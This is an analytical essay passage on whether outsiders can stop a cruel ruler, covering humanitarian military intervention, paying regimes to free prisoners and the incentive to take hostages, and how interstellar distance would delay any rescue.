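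NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to stop Serbian forces attacking Albanians in Kosovo. Its members also feared a wider Balkan war and more refugees. During the 78 days of bombing, Serbian forces expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed thousands, and NATO's bombs killed roughly 500 civilians. Yugoslavia then withdrew its forces from Kosovo and most of the refugees went home, but revenge attacks drove out many of Kosovo's Serbs and Roma.

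In Libya, the air strikes began as Muammar Gaddafi's army approached the rebel city of Benghazi. The intervening powers went on to help the rebels overthrow him, and years of civil war followed. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee criticised the government for failing to recognise that the threat to civilians was overstated. It is hard to know how great the threat was, because the army never took the city. More generally, when an intervention comes early enough to prevent a massacre, there is little evidence that one would have happened.

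### El Fasher, where nobody intervened

Governments had far more warning about the massacre that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) carried out in El Fasher in October 2025. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the British parliament, Raymond (2026) says the Yale laboratory he directs had concluded by July 2023 that a full-scale attack on the city was likely. The laboratory issued nearly 70 reports during the siege. The UN estimates the RSF killed at least 6,000 people in the first days, and Raymond's laboratory thinks the total for October and November may have reached 60,000.

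Some outsiders supported the attackers. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) accuses the United Arab Emirates of giving the RSF military support in breach of a UN arms embargo, which the Emirates deny. It also reports that Colombian contractors who had trained at bases in the Emirates operated drones and artillery on the front line. According to the same report, a year after the massacre the RSF's commander had faced no sanctions beyond those the Biden administration imposed before it.

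The embargo covers only Darfur. The United States wants to extend it to all of Sudan, but China and Russia oppose this (Massoud, 2026, *UN Security Council extends arms embargo in Sudan's Darfur*). The Council's three African members also oppose the American proposals, and the Council has extended the existing measures only until 11 December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حرب المسيّرات في السودان تثير قلقاً إنسانياً لدى مجلس الأمن*. In June 2026 the Council demanded that the RSF halt its assault on another city, El Obeid (allAfrica, 2026, *Sudan*), but nobody sent troops to enforce the demand.

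*Protecting Civilians In Sudan* (Andemariam, Khair and Delbaere) calls for a force to protect civilians and lists the usual objections: the UN Security Council veto, the lack of Sudanese consent, the cost and the absence of any "peace to keep". The Rapid Support Forces are a militia without nuclear weapons in one of the world's poorer countries. If other powers won't confront them, they seem unlikely to confront a ruler whose AI is as good as their own.

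### How atrocities end

Foreign armed intervention has rarely ended mass atrocities since 1945. Conley and Hazlett (2021), in *How very massive atrocities end*, studied all 43 atrocities in that period that killed at least 50,000 civilians. Sixteen ended when the perpetrators had achieved their goals, sixteen when they kept power but switched to methods that no longer involved mass killing, and eleven with their military defeat. Foreign armed intervention was the main cause in only four cases, and neutral peacekeepers ended none. Bellamy (2015), in *When states go bad*, surveyed mass killings by states over the same period and similarly found that about half ended only when the perpetrators decided to stop. Many people still picture genocides ending when foreign soldiers arrive. SSRC's *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy* traces this picture partly to the liberation of the Nazi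 camps, and warns against assuming that it is typical.

These figures are discouraging for the subjects of the twentieth domain. A government that kills to eliminate a group eventually runs out of victims, and one that kills to defeat a rebellion may find an easier way to do it. A sadist has no such stopping point, and no other method would give him what he wants. His abuse would end only if he were defeated, which is how about a quarter of the atrocities ended. However, both studies cover only killing. A ruler who kept his victims alive might never meet Conley and Hazlett's threshold, and we know less about how that kind of abuse ends.

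### Whether intervention reduces the killing

Intervention can save lives without ending an atrocity. In a 2005 study, the political scientist Matthew Krain examined every genocide and politicide (mass killing of political opponents) under way between 1955 and 1997 to test whether intervention changed the severity of the killing, measured on a scale based on annual deaths. According to ScienceBlog's *Direct military interventions can slow or stop genocide*, only interventions that openly challenged the perpetrator appeared to reduce the killing, and these generally did not make matters worse for the victims.

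Outside intervention may have only a small effect. Peace Science Digest's *Identifying the Most Effective Form of Intervention to Mitigate Mass Atrocities* summarises a 2020 study by Michael Broache and Kate Cronin-Furman of data from 1975 to 2008. When perpetrators were targeting an ethnic group, military action against them raised the estimated chance that the killing would become less severe from 16.5% to 22%. When the victims were political opponents, military action had no clear effect, but a single Amnesty International report was associated with an increase in that chance from 63% to 66.5%. Economic sanctions had no clear effect on either kind of killing. The link with Amnesty's reports fits an earlier finding in Krain's *J'Accuse! Does Naming and Shaming Perpetrators Reduce the Severity of Genocides* (2012). But publicity works on rulers who care about their reputation or need outside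 support.

The studies disagree about neutral interventions, in which outsiders act against violence from every side. *Conflict escalation during neutral and biased humanitarian military interventions* (Saeed 2022) covers 41 interventions from 1945 to 2019. Average daily deaths fell in 13 of the 15 neutral interventions with figures from before and during the intervention. They also fell in five of seven interventions against governments, but in Kosovo they rose from about 4 to 25. New violence broke out within five years in three of those seven.

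Saeed counts battle-related deaths, while Krain, like Conley and Hazlett, studies the mass killing of civilians. Neutral troops can plausibly separate two armies that are both tired of fighting. Separating the sides wouldn't help in a domain where one has all the weapons and the other is in its prisons, so Krain's results are more relevant here.

The political scientist Taylor Seybolt reports a more hopeful finding in *Humanitarian Military Intervention* (SIPRI, 2007). He estimates how many lives were saved by each of 17 operations in six conflict areas of the 1990s, including Rwanda and Kosovo, and finds that most saved some. Every conflict had both successes and failures, which he attributes mainly to the interveners' objectives and strategy. But several of these operations delivered or protected aid, which is easier than defeating a regime. An operation can also save many lives without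 shortening the war. HSFK's *Humanitarian military interventions from 1947 to 2005* reports that the 31 interventions it covers, overall, neither shortened nor prolonged the wars and genocides.

All of these results could mislead because governments don't choose where to intervene at random. The studies will exaggerate what intervention could do elsewhere if governments go only where victory looks easy, and understate it if they wait for the worst cases. Seybolt has to estimate how many people would have died without each operation, which nobody can observe.

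### Which rulers outsiders attack

The six interventions suggest that outsiders act against weak or nearby regimes when they also have other reasons to. Six famous cases aren't enough to test this, but Saeed lists 41 interventions, nine of them directed mainly against governments. Those of the nine for which he gives death rates took place in Côte d'Ivoire, Haiti, Iraq (twice), Libya, Moldova and Yugoslavia, none of which was a great power. Proximity matters less consistently. In 2000, for instance, Britain sent troops to Sierra Leone, although it was far away and Britain had little to gain. Sierra Leone's government wanted help, and the rebels it faced were lightly armed.

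Motives are harder to test because Saeed's data can leave out rescues carried out for selfish reasons. The data come from Gromes and Dembinski's *Practices and outcomes of humanitarian military interventions* (2019), which includes an intervention only if the intervening leaders claimed to be reducing violence in the target country. The list therefore includes India in 1971 and Tanzania in 1979 but not Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, although few interventions have stopped so much killing.

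Rivalry between great powers also seems to make intervention rarer. Six of the 41 interventions began between 1945 and 1990, about one every eight years. The other 35 came after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal, at a rate of more than one a year. Some of the increase may be a change in vocabulary, since Cold War governments had less reason to describe their wars as humanitarian. But if even part of it is real, interventions would probably be rarer in a world of twenty equal powers than they were in the 1990s.

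### What nuclear weapons change

None of the countries on Saeed's list had nuclear weapons at the time. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo, but when Russia shelled and bombed the Chechen city of Grozny that winter, Western governments only protested. Russia had nuclear weapons, but it was also much stronger than Yugoslavia in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. North Korea's case doesn't isolate it either, because before its first nuclear test in 2006 the country already had China's protection and enough artillery to do terrible damage to Seoul.

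Still, nuclear weapons could deter a rescue. In a made-up example, an invasion would free a million people from torture but have a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 50 million. The expected number of deaths is 2.5 million, more than twice the number of people freed. But if the torture would otherwise continue for centuries, the invasion would spare many more people, and the same risk might be worth taking.

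A ruler's nuclear threat is most believable when he has nothing left to lose. He is unlikely to launch missiles over a travel ban, but he might if an army were approaching his palace. In 2024, Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region without provoking a nuclear attack, so even an invasion can be too limited to trigger one. But if a sadist won't respond to limited pressure, other countries would have to remove him to stop the atrocities, and the attempt would leave him with nothing to lose.

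Other rulers may also have learned from Libya to keep their weapons. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and lost power in 2011. That year, North Korea's government publicly described the disarmament as a trick to make Libya easier to invade. So an intervention that saves people in one country can make rulers elsewhere harder to remove.

### Waiting for someone else

Even if intervention is possible, each power may prefer to let another do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose *N* equal powers would each gain a benefit *b* if the torture stopped, perhaps because it distresses their citizens. Any one of them can stop it alone, at a cost *c* smaller than *b*.

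A power that acts gets *b* − *c*. A power that stays out gets *b* unless all the others stay out too. If each power stays out with probability *q*, staying out is therefore worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)) on average. In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, since otherwise every power would pick the better one. This gives *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, so the chance that nobody acts, *q*^*N*, is (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). The table assumes that the cost *c* is half the benefit *b*, and its last row is for the sadist's nineteen neighbours.

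| Powers | Chance that a given power acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 19 | 4% | 48% |

In the model, the powers are identical, decide once and at the same time, and can't make agreements. If the powers are unequal, one may be the obvious volunteer. India, Vietnam and Tanzania each had much more at stake than anyone else, and each acted more or less alone. The powers could also agree in advance on who will act, or set up a standing force to do it. The model also has other equilibria, in which one power always acts because everyone expects it to.

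Experiments give another reason not to take the percentages literally. In a 2017 study, the economists Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but that larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

Other features of the model are too optimistic. If the powers can wait, each has a reason to see whether another acts first, and people suffer in the meantime. If each power would lose more than it gained by intervening, none will, however many there are. One volunteer is often not enough. PRIF's *Institutional Design of Humanitarian Military Interventions* notes that states rarely intervene alone. Several powers would probably have to fight together against a domain as strong as each of their own, and none would want to begin without being sure the others would join.

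### Whether AI will favour defence

Outside intervention depends on how difficult an invasion would be. Conditions are defence-dominant if holding a domain is much easier than conquering it, and nobody knows whether advanced AI will create such conditions.

Intervention may become harder partly because AI makes surprise harder. An invader has to gather and move forces, and AI can search satellite images and other data for signs of this. In the war in Ukraine, cheap drones have already made it very dangerous for either side to move troops and vehicles near the front. An automated army would also be less likely to collapse. Pakistan's soldiers surrendered in East Pakistan and many of Idi Amin's soldiers fled, but machines would keep fighting unless someone disabled them.

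But AI could also help attackers find flaws in the software that runs those machines. If every unit had the same flaw, the whole army could fail at once. AI could also track submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and accuracy were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. An attacker confident of destroying all of a ruler's missiles would have less to fear from him. A domain commanded by one man might also collapse if he died, so a precise strike on him could achieve what used to require an invasion. However, he might have left his AI instructions to follow if he were killed.

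The balance may change as both sides invest more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in some kinds of conflict, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A few attackers can exploit gaps in a thin defence, but a defender with enough resources can close nearly all of them. For example, if AI made it easy to search software for flaws, a defender might eventually fix everything an attacker could find. This would favour the sadist in the long run if he survived the earlier period and kept up with the technology.

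An outside power that can destroy a ruler's infrastructure may still be unable to free his subjects. In Sudan, the UN attributed 29 drone strikes on power and fuel stations in 11 states to the Rapid Support Forces in about two weeks of 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Drones can evidently do damage across a large country, but someone still has to take control of a prison to release the prisoners. And if every power can cheaply wreck every other power's infrastructure, a sadistic ruler can deter a rescue by threatening to retaliate. His subjects would gain much only if attackers became able to disarm or capture his territory, not just damage it.

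### The case against intervening

Some people think other powers should usually stay out even when they could win. One reason is that aggressors claim humanitarian motives. Hitler demanded the Sudetenland in 1938 on the grounds that its Germans were being mistreated, and Vladimir Putin claimed in 2022 that he was invading Ukraine to stop a genocide. At the General Assembly's 2026 debate, Cuba's delegate objected that there are no clear criteria for who decides when the responsibility to protect (R2P) applies, and that stronger states use humanitarian language as a pretext for changing governments. Some of those states have poor records of their own. Requiring Security Council approval guards against pretexts, but it also lets permanent members veto action against cruel rulers who are their allies.

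Intervention can also hurt the people it is supposed to save. *Managing threat, cost, and incentive to kill* argues that perpetrators kill more when outsiders first arrive, until the outsiders have shown that they will stay. Its analysis of interventions from 1955 to 2005 supports this, and finds that impartial interventions do best in the long term. Bellamy warns that arming rebels can produce a long civil war with atrocities, which he considers the worst outcome. The political scientist Alan Kuperman has argued that the hope of rescue can encourage weak groups to rebel, and so provoke massacres that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Kuperman's objection has little force if a ruler's subjects cannot rebel.

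Another objection to intervention is based on self-determination. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who haven't won their own freedom are unlikely to keep it once foreigners leave. Libya and Uganda give this some support, although Bangladesh has survived as an independent state for more than half a century. Michael Walzer defended a version of Mill's view in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), but made an exception for massacre and enslavement because he thought it made little sense to insist that people free themselves from a government that is slaughtering them.

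That exception would seem to cover the sadist's subjects. Mill assumes that people can fight for their freedom and become capable of self-government by doing so. Against an automated army, they would have no chance of winning, however much they wanted to be free. Foreigners who removed the sadist would still face a hard question about what to do next, since his machines would obey whoever took them over.

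## Paying a regime to stop, and the incentive to take hostages

Outsiders who can't or won't fight a cruel ruler can still offer him money, as Belgium did when it took the Congo from Leopold. Paying is usually cheaper than a war, and it can free people without fighting. But a ruler who learns that other countries will pay to end suffering has a reason to cause more of it.

### Telling a trade from a threat

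*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, discusses both trades and threats. Someone who pays to have a caged bird set free is making a trade, which leaves both sides better off than if they had never met. Suppose instead that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. This is a threat, which leaves its target worse off than if the two had never met, whether or not he gives in.

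Whether such a deal is a trade or extortion depends on what the ruler would have done with no prospect of payment. Suppose torture in the twentieth domain is as bad for its neighbours as losing 10 units of wealth, and they pay the ruler 4 units to end it. If he would have tortured people anyway, the deal is a trade, and the neighbours lose 4 instead of 10. If he started only because he expected to be paid, it is extortion, and they lose 4 instead of nothing. An observer would see the same prisons and the same payment in both cases.

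Many rulers would fall somewhere between the pure sadist and the pure hostage-taker. A ruler might hold 1,000 victims for his own pleasure and seize another 2,000 for ransom. A pure hostage-taker would also like to pass for a sadist, because people are more willing to pay someone if they don't think the prospect of payment caused his cruelty. In future he might be able to become one. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that some groups could modify themselves to produce things others hate unless they are paid. A greedy ruler who made himself a sadist for this purpose would be cruel even if nobody paid him, although he became that way for the money.

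### East Germany's prisoners

The best-documented case is West Germany's purchase of political prisoners from East Germany. It grew out of efforts by the Protestant church, which obtained the release of 15 prisoners in the early 1960s for three wagonloads of potash, according to a talk by the historian Johannes Raschka, summarised in Gedenkbibliothek zu Ehren der Opfer des Stalinismus' *Freikauf politischer Häftlinge 1963-1989* (2003). The government made its first purchase in October 1963, when eight prisoners crossed the border by bus. Fürstenau (2012), in *The price of freedom*, puts the total at 205,000 marks, or about 25,600 per prisoner, while Raschka gave 40,000 per prisoner. The price later rose, and Wolfgang Vogel, the East Berlin lawyer who negotiated the deals, put it at 95,847 marks per prisoner in an interview covered by Stars and Stripes' *E. German lawyer tells of deals to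 buy prisoners' freedom* (1990). West Germany paid mostly in goods, such as fruit and machinery.

The table adds up the yearly figures in Wölbern's *Der Freikauf politischer Häftlinge aus der DDR von 1962/63 bis 1990* (2008). The payments also covered people whom East Germany let emigrate to join their families.

| Years | Prisoners bought | Family reunifications | Paid (million marks) |
|---|---|---|---|
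| 1964–69 | 4,973 | 2,406 | 235 |
| 1970–79 | 11,092 | 27,738 | 1,000 |
| 1980–89 | 15,603 | 184,875 | 2,137 |

A final 65 million marks followed in 1990. The prisoners in the table add up to 31,668. The usual total, 33,755, is 2,087 higher, which is exactly the number of prisoners who went west under an East German amnesty in 1972.

In 1983 West Germany also guaranteed a loan of a billion marks to East Germany in return for verbal promises of easier travel and emigration. According to Chronik der Mauer, an online history of the Berlin Wall, the number of people leaving with permission rose from 7,729 in 1983 to 34,982 in 1984.

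In 1986 Heinrich Windelen, the West German minister responsible, refused to publish the price his government paid for prisoners because he didn't want to encourage East Germany to "stock up" on them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2,500 Political Prisoners Ransomed by W. Germany* (1986). Some evidence suggests he was right to worry. In a Dresden case in 1974, the prosecution had asked for 18 months when East Berlin instructed it to ask for two years. The prosecutor told the judge that the extra time wouldn't hurt the defendant, and that East Germany needed foreign currency.

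Payment did put more people in prison, but some of them sought arrest because they expected the regime to sell them to West Germany. About a third of the 370 former political prisoners Raschka questioned had counted on being bought out. The secret police found that 146 people, about 17% of those in prison for trying to emigrate, had provoked their arrest in 1986 as a quick way to the West. A senior officer complained the next year that the purchases had largely destroyed prison's deterrent effect.

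Nobody knows whether the payments led East Germany to hold more political prisoners. By one estimate, it had 5,000 to 7,000 in 1960, before the purchases began, and the number stayed in that range until 1989. It doesn't look as if the regime was accumulating prisoners to sell, although the number might have fallen without the payments. Windelen put the number at only about 2,000 in 1986, so even how many prisoners there were is uncertain.

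### Romania, North Korea and Sudan

Romania sold exit permits to far more people. Radu Ioanid estimates in *The Ransom of the Jews* (2005) that Israel paid roughly $112 million for about 40,000 Jews between 1968 and 1989. West Germany paid for more than 200,000 ethnic Germans over much the same period. Ceaușescu couldn't easily increase the number of Jews and Germans in Romania, but he could make it harder for them to leave. In November 1982 he decreed that emigrants must first repay the cost of their education in foreign currency. He dropped the demand in 1983, after the United States threatened to end Romania's trade privileges and West Germany agreed to pay more per person. This was close to a pure threat, since he created the obstacle and then took money to remove it.

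Food aid to North Korea is a less clear case, because donors gave most of it to relieve hunger. The United States sent more than 2 million tonnes between 1995 and 2009, and some of it was effectively part of a bargain. In 1999 American inspectors gained access to a suspected nuclear site at about the time the United States pledged some 600,000 tonnes. In February 2012 it offered another 240,000 tonnes alongside a North Korean freeze on nuclear and missile tests, then cancelled the shipment when North Korea launched a rocket. In *Famine in North Korea* (2007), Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland found that the government cut its own commercial food imports as aid arrived, so the aid partly paid for whatever it bought instead. Nobody has shown that the government starved people to attract aid, but the aid did make the consequences of not feeding them less severe for the government.

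During Sudan's civil war, militias from the Baggara, an Arab people, raided Dinka villages and carried off women and children as slaves. From 1995 the charity Christian Solidarity International bought many of them back, usually for around $50 each. In autumn 2000 an American student working with the charity helped free 4,000 people, according to a Macmillan economics textbook. A rival charity, Christian Freedom International, objected that the money could make things worse.

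Christian Solidarity International replied that raids had become less frequent since 1998, while its purchases had increased. *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* (Rogers and Swinnerton, 2004) points out that other people were trying to stop the raids at the same time, and finds no evidence that could settle the matter. In 2002, journalists reported that some of the supposed slaves were local people pretending to be captives for a share of the money. The charity denied this, but the dispute shows that buyers need to verify that the people they pay for are captives.

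### What a market model predicts

Economists lack good data, so they have used a model of supply and demand. *Elasticity* measures how strongly a quantity responds to a price. If a 1% rise in the price of slaves leads owners to hold 1% fewer, the elasticity of demand, *d*, is 1. If the same rise leads raiders to capture 3% more people, the elasticity of supply, *s*, is 3.

Suppose owners hold *Q* slaves and outsiders buy freedom for *R* people. The extra demand raises the price by a fraction *x*, so owners want *Qdx* fewer slaves and raiders capture *Qsx* more. Together these supply the *R* people freed, so *R* = *Qx*(*d* + *s*). The number still held therefore falls by *Qdx*, which equals *R* × *d*/(*d* + *s*). The table is an illustration with *d* = 1 and 1,000 people freed.

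| Elasticity of supply | Extra people seized | Fall in the number held |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 750 | 250 |
| 99 | 990 | 10 |

An example in Macmillan's *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic* has the same one-to-three ratio as the third row. The price doubles from $15 to $30 and the outsiders free 1,600 people, but traffickers seize 1,200 more than before, so the number held falls by only 400. In Macmillan's *Slave Redemption Works Best*, the supply is fixed and every purchase reduces the number held by one. The philosopher Martin Bunzl writes in *Fusion* that he had feared each purchase might lead to more than one new enslavement. Economists convinced him that buying ten people's freedom leads to at most ten new enslavements, and probably fewer.

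That is reassuring about the number of people held, but purchases can still increase the number seized. In the third row, 250 fewer people remain in slavery and 750 more are seized in raids. If being seized and held until someone buys you is more than a third as bad as staying enslaved, the purchases do more harm than good. Raiders in Sudan often killed the men of a village, burned it, and raped or beat the women they took, so Rogers and Swinnerton advise extreme caution there. They are less worried about traffickers who lure people with false promises, because the worst treatment may begin only after the sale.

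Their own model includes the time it takes to find a buyer. A raider with a one-in-twelve chance of finding one each month waits a year on average. If charities double his chances, he waits six months, which makes raiding more profitable even at the same price. So a steady price of $50 doesn't show that the purchases are harmless. If a slave's work is worth $100 to an owner, the owner won't sell for $50, but a raider who has no use for a slave might, so the charities would free only recent captives. Overall, though, the model predicts that the purchases leave fewer people in lasting slavery.

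Both models describe many competing raiders, whereas the twentieth ruler controls the whole supply of captives in his domain and can choose how many to seize and what to charge. Unlike the raiders, he may also want victims for himself, in which case he will replace any he sells if he can do so easily.

Digital captives would be the worst case. If the ruler can copy them at almost no cost, supply is almost perfectly elastic, and buying captives' freedom would barely reduce the number he holds. He could sell a million minds and run a million copies the next day if he had enough chips. The buyers would have a million free minds to look after, which may be good in itself, but they could have created as many happy minds without paying him.

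### Threats between people with different values

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that trade between people with different values is the most likely way to reach a future almost as good as possible. For example, people who want an ordinary utopia could have the Milky Way, while people who want as much happiness as possible take the other galaxies. A minority who care about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well. But this arrangement also rewards threats, because anyone who knows what others care about can threaten to harm it.

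The damage depends on how we value the future. If rulers carry out enough threats to use up a small but meaningful share of all resources, Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future is likely only on views where value is bounded, goods and bads are aggregated jointly, and bads don't count much more than goods. On those views, good things elsewhere make up for the harm.

On views that use separate aggregation, the future will probably be worth nothing at best if the lower limit on value is at least as far from zero as the upper limit, and worse than nothing if there is no lower limit. If something prevented the threats, trade would produce a mostly great future on every view except the linear ones. Linear views would still do poorly because people who want every galaxy for their own purposes have little to gain from trading with each other.

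Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with good values are less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. They also say they haven't studied the subject closely, and that little public work exists because writing about threats can give people ideas. MacAskill is optimistic about trade, with the "big caveat" that his optimism leaves s-risks aside.

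*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists "differential commitment credibility" among the reasons why bargaining with fanatics fails. A greedy ruler who makes a threat may be bluffing, because carrying it out usually has some downside for him. A fanatic who thinks his prisoners deserve to suffer would be glad to carry out his threat. But his promises are harder to believe, because he regards compromise as betrayal and lying to the wicked as legitimate. Suppose ending the torture is worth 100 to his neighbours, but they think there is only a 30% chance that he would keep his word. They will offer at most 30, so if he wants 40, there is no deal.

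AI might make promises easier to believe, since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to allow unbreakable contracts. But a ruler could use the same technology to bind himself to a threat.

### Refusing to pay

If a ruler takes hostages only for money, and knows that nobody will ever pay, he has no reason to take any. But a policy of never paying is hard to keep once he has hostages. Italy tried to solve this problem in 1991 with a law that froze the assets of kidnap victims' families. Kidnappings became rare afterwards, but they had already been falling before the law.

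Studies of terrorist kidnapping suggest that payment encourages more of it. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler, 2016) estimates that successful negotiations by terrorists between 2001 and 2013 led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. But refusing to pay puts hostages' lives at greater risk. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman, 2017) found that jihadist groups had freed 81% of their hostages from continental Europe, where several governments pay, and 25% of those from the United States, which refuses. The gap may partly reflect the captors' particular hatred of Americans.

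The main objection to refusing payment is that it abandons people already in prison to protect unidentified others who might be imprisoned later. The Goethe-Institut's *Negotiations in the shadows* tells the story of Eva-Maria Neumann, who went to an East German prison after trying to escape with her husband and small daughter. West Germany bought the parents' freedom. Under a strict rule against payment, they would have served their full sentences, and East Germany might then have sent them back to their old lives.

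The objection is even stronger if the ruler would be cruel anyway, because refusing to pay then deters nothing. His neighbours may not know whether he is that kind of ruler or a hostage-taker, so they have to weigh both possibilities. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that paying frees 1,000 people, but a hostage-taker would respond by seizing 1,500 others. If all of these people would suffer equally, paying reduces suffering on average as long as the chance that he is a hostage-taker is below two-thirds. If he can copy digital victims, the 1,500 could become 1.5 billion, and even a tiny chance that he is a hostage-taker would make paying a mistake.

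Refusing to pay also works only if every state does it. If eighteen neighbours refuse and the nineteenth pays, the ruler still has a reason to take hostages. Yet the nineteenth may be acting out of compassion, and its citizens can point to the people it has saved.

### Paying for changes that last

Payment is safer if it buys something that outsiders can check and the ruler can't easily undo. West Germany could see the prisoners it had paid for get off the bus, and East Germany couldn't easily take them back, though it could arrest other people. Belgium did better by buying out Leopold's rule. The twentieth ruler might sell a prison district, or some of his chips, which take much longer to replace than copies of a mind. The buyers would have to make sure he didn't spend their money on new chips. Paying in food instead of cash may not help, since North Korea's government could respond to food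 aid by importing less food and spending the savings on other things.

Rogers and Swinnerton suggest paying the Baggara not to raid. If a ruler received a yearly payment that stopped when the abuse resumed, he would gain nothing by seizing extra captives to sell. But he could ask for more each year, and another ruler might take up torture to get the same terms. The arrangement also needs inspections good enough to detect renewed abuse, which may be impossible with digital minds.

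### Making threats less harmful

Another approach is to make threats less terrible, on the assumption that rulers will carry out some of them. Tobias Baumann, who co-wrote the main paper on malevolent actors, proposed it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018). An AI that bargains for someone could acquire an extra goal, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size, and give it as much weight as a goal like preventing torture. An extortionist could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to torture people, and no one would be tortured if the bargaining failed.

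The extortionist has to believe that the AI cares about the sphere, and making the sphere must be at least as easy for him as torturing people. The AI must also give in no more often than before, or it will attract more threats. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer develop a more general version of this idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2021). They look for instructions that two sides could give their representatives without leaving either side worse off, however the representatives would originally have played.

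These ideas are still mostly theoretical, and they work only on rulers who make threats for gain. Someone like Alice, who doesn't care about animals either way, would lose nothing by threatening to make a platinum sphere instead, but a sadist or a fanatic would, because he values the suffering itself.

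## Distance in space as a barrier to intervention

Outsiders can fight a cruel ruler or bargain with him only if they can reach him. On Earth, distance is rarely the obstacle. News of the massacre at El Fasher spread worldwide within days, and aircraft could have reached the city in hours. If people or digital minds settle space, some territories may be so far away that nobody elsewhere could learn of an atrocity, let alone stop it, within a human lifetime.

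### How long victims would wait

Neither news nor rescuers can travel faster than light. If a domain is *d* light years from potential rescuers and ships travel at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, news takes *d* years to reach them and help takes another *d*/*v* years to arrive. The victims therefore wait at least *d*(1 + 1/*v*) years.

Suppose a ruler starts torturing his subjects in year 0, and the nearest power willing to help is 100 light years away. It learns of the abuse in year 100 and immediately sends a fleet at half the speed of light, which arrives in year 300. Light from the launch reaches the ruler in year 200, so he has a century to prepare. By the time the fleet arrives, the original victims may be dead, or a kinder successor may have freed everyone. A digital mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one would experience those 300 years as 300,000. Even at 99% of the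 speed of light, the fleet would not arrive until year 201.

| Distance to the domain | News arrives after | Fleet at half light speed takes | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years (a nearby star) | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 100 light years | 100 years | 200 years | 300 years |
| 100,000 light years (across our galaxy) | 100,000 years | 200,000 years | 300,000 years |
| 2.5 million light years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | 7.5 million years |

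Delays are much shorter within the solar system. A message takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and about four hours to reach Neptune. British officials ran much of India around 1800 even though letters to Britain took about six months each way, so a lag of hours needn't prevent government. Travel is slower than communication. With present rockets, a trip to Mars takes six to nine months, and good launch opportunities come only every 26 months.

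Even half the speed of light is a generous assumption for travel between stars. The Voyager 1 probe would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. Accelerating a 10,000-tonne ship to half the speed of light would take at least as much energy as 1,300 or so years of the world's electricity generation at the current rate. To stop using a rocket whose exhaust left at a tenth of the speed of light, the ship would need about 240 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrived. A magnetic sail might do some of the braking instead.

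Help may never reach a distant galaxy, because the space between galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Light that leaves here today will never reach most of the galaxies we can see. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a 2025 forum post, writes that in 100 to 150 billion years the Local Group, which contains our galaxy and Andromeda, will have lost all contact with the rest of the universe. The exact date depends on how the expansion behaves in the far future. Astronomers here would still receive ever fainter light from before the loss of contact, but would never learn what happened afterwards.

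Distance also affects what outsiders can see and whether subjects can leave. Picking out a building a kilometre wide from 100 light years away would require telescopes working together across about 470,000 km, more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Such telescopes might reveal a prison camp, but not what a computer was running. A refugee who asked a domain that far away for asylum would wait 200 years for the answer. A digital mind could leave as a radio signal, but only if it got control of the ruler's transmitter.

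### Rulers who control the air

Settlers on the Moon or Mars will need machines to breathe. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008), the astrobiologist Charles Cockell argued that lethal surroundings will force settlements to adopt far more safety rules than any community on Earth, and that people who depend on one another so closely are easy to control. Some of King Leopold II's subjects in the Congo fled into the forest, but anyone who left a Mars settlement without a working suit would soon die. Cockell expected space to nurture "some of the most appalling tyrannies that human society can contrive", and feared that the laws needed to protect freedom there might become despotic.

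His later *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* adds that great distances encourage isolation and self-sufficiency. Self-sufficiency would remove the dependence on foreign trade that helped reformers expose and end Leopold's rule.

Cockell (2022) considers centralised power inevitable in such places, since anarchy would lead to disaster, and useful for keeping people alive. In *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State* (Cockell, 2009), he recommended many institutions that encourage competition. He has also proposed designing equipment to protect liberty, which he calls freedom engineering. Ground Based Space Matters' *Freedom Engineering* (2021) suggests plentiful, reliable spacesuits and, in every habitat, a machine like NASA's MOXIE, which made oxygen from the Martian atmosphere.

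MOXIE produced at best about 12 grams of oxygen an hour, and a person uses about 35, so each settler would need three such machines. They would also need a power supply and spare parts that the ruler couldn't cut off. He could confiscate the machines, but he would have to do so openly, and people might resist before they ran out of air.

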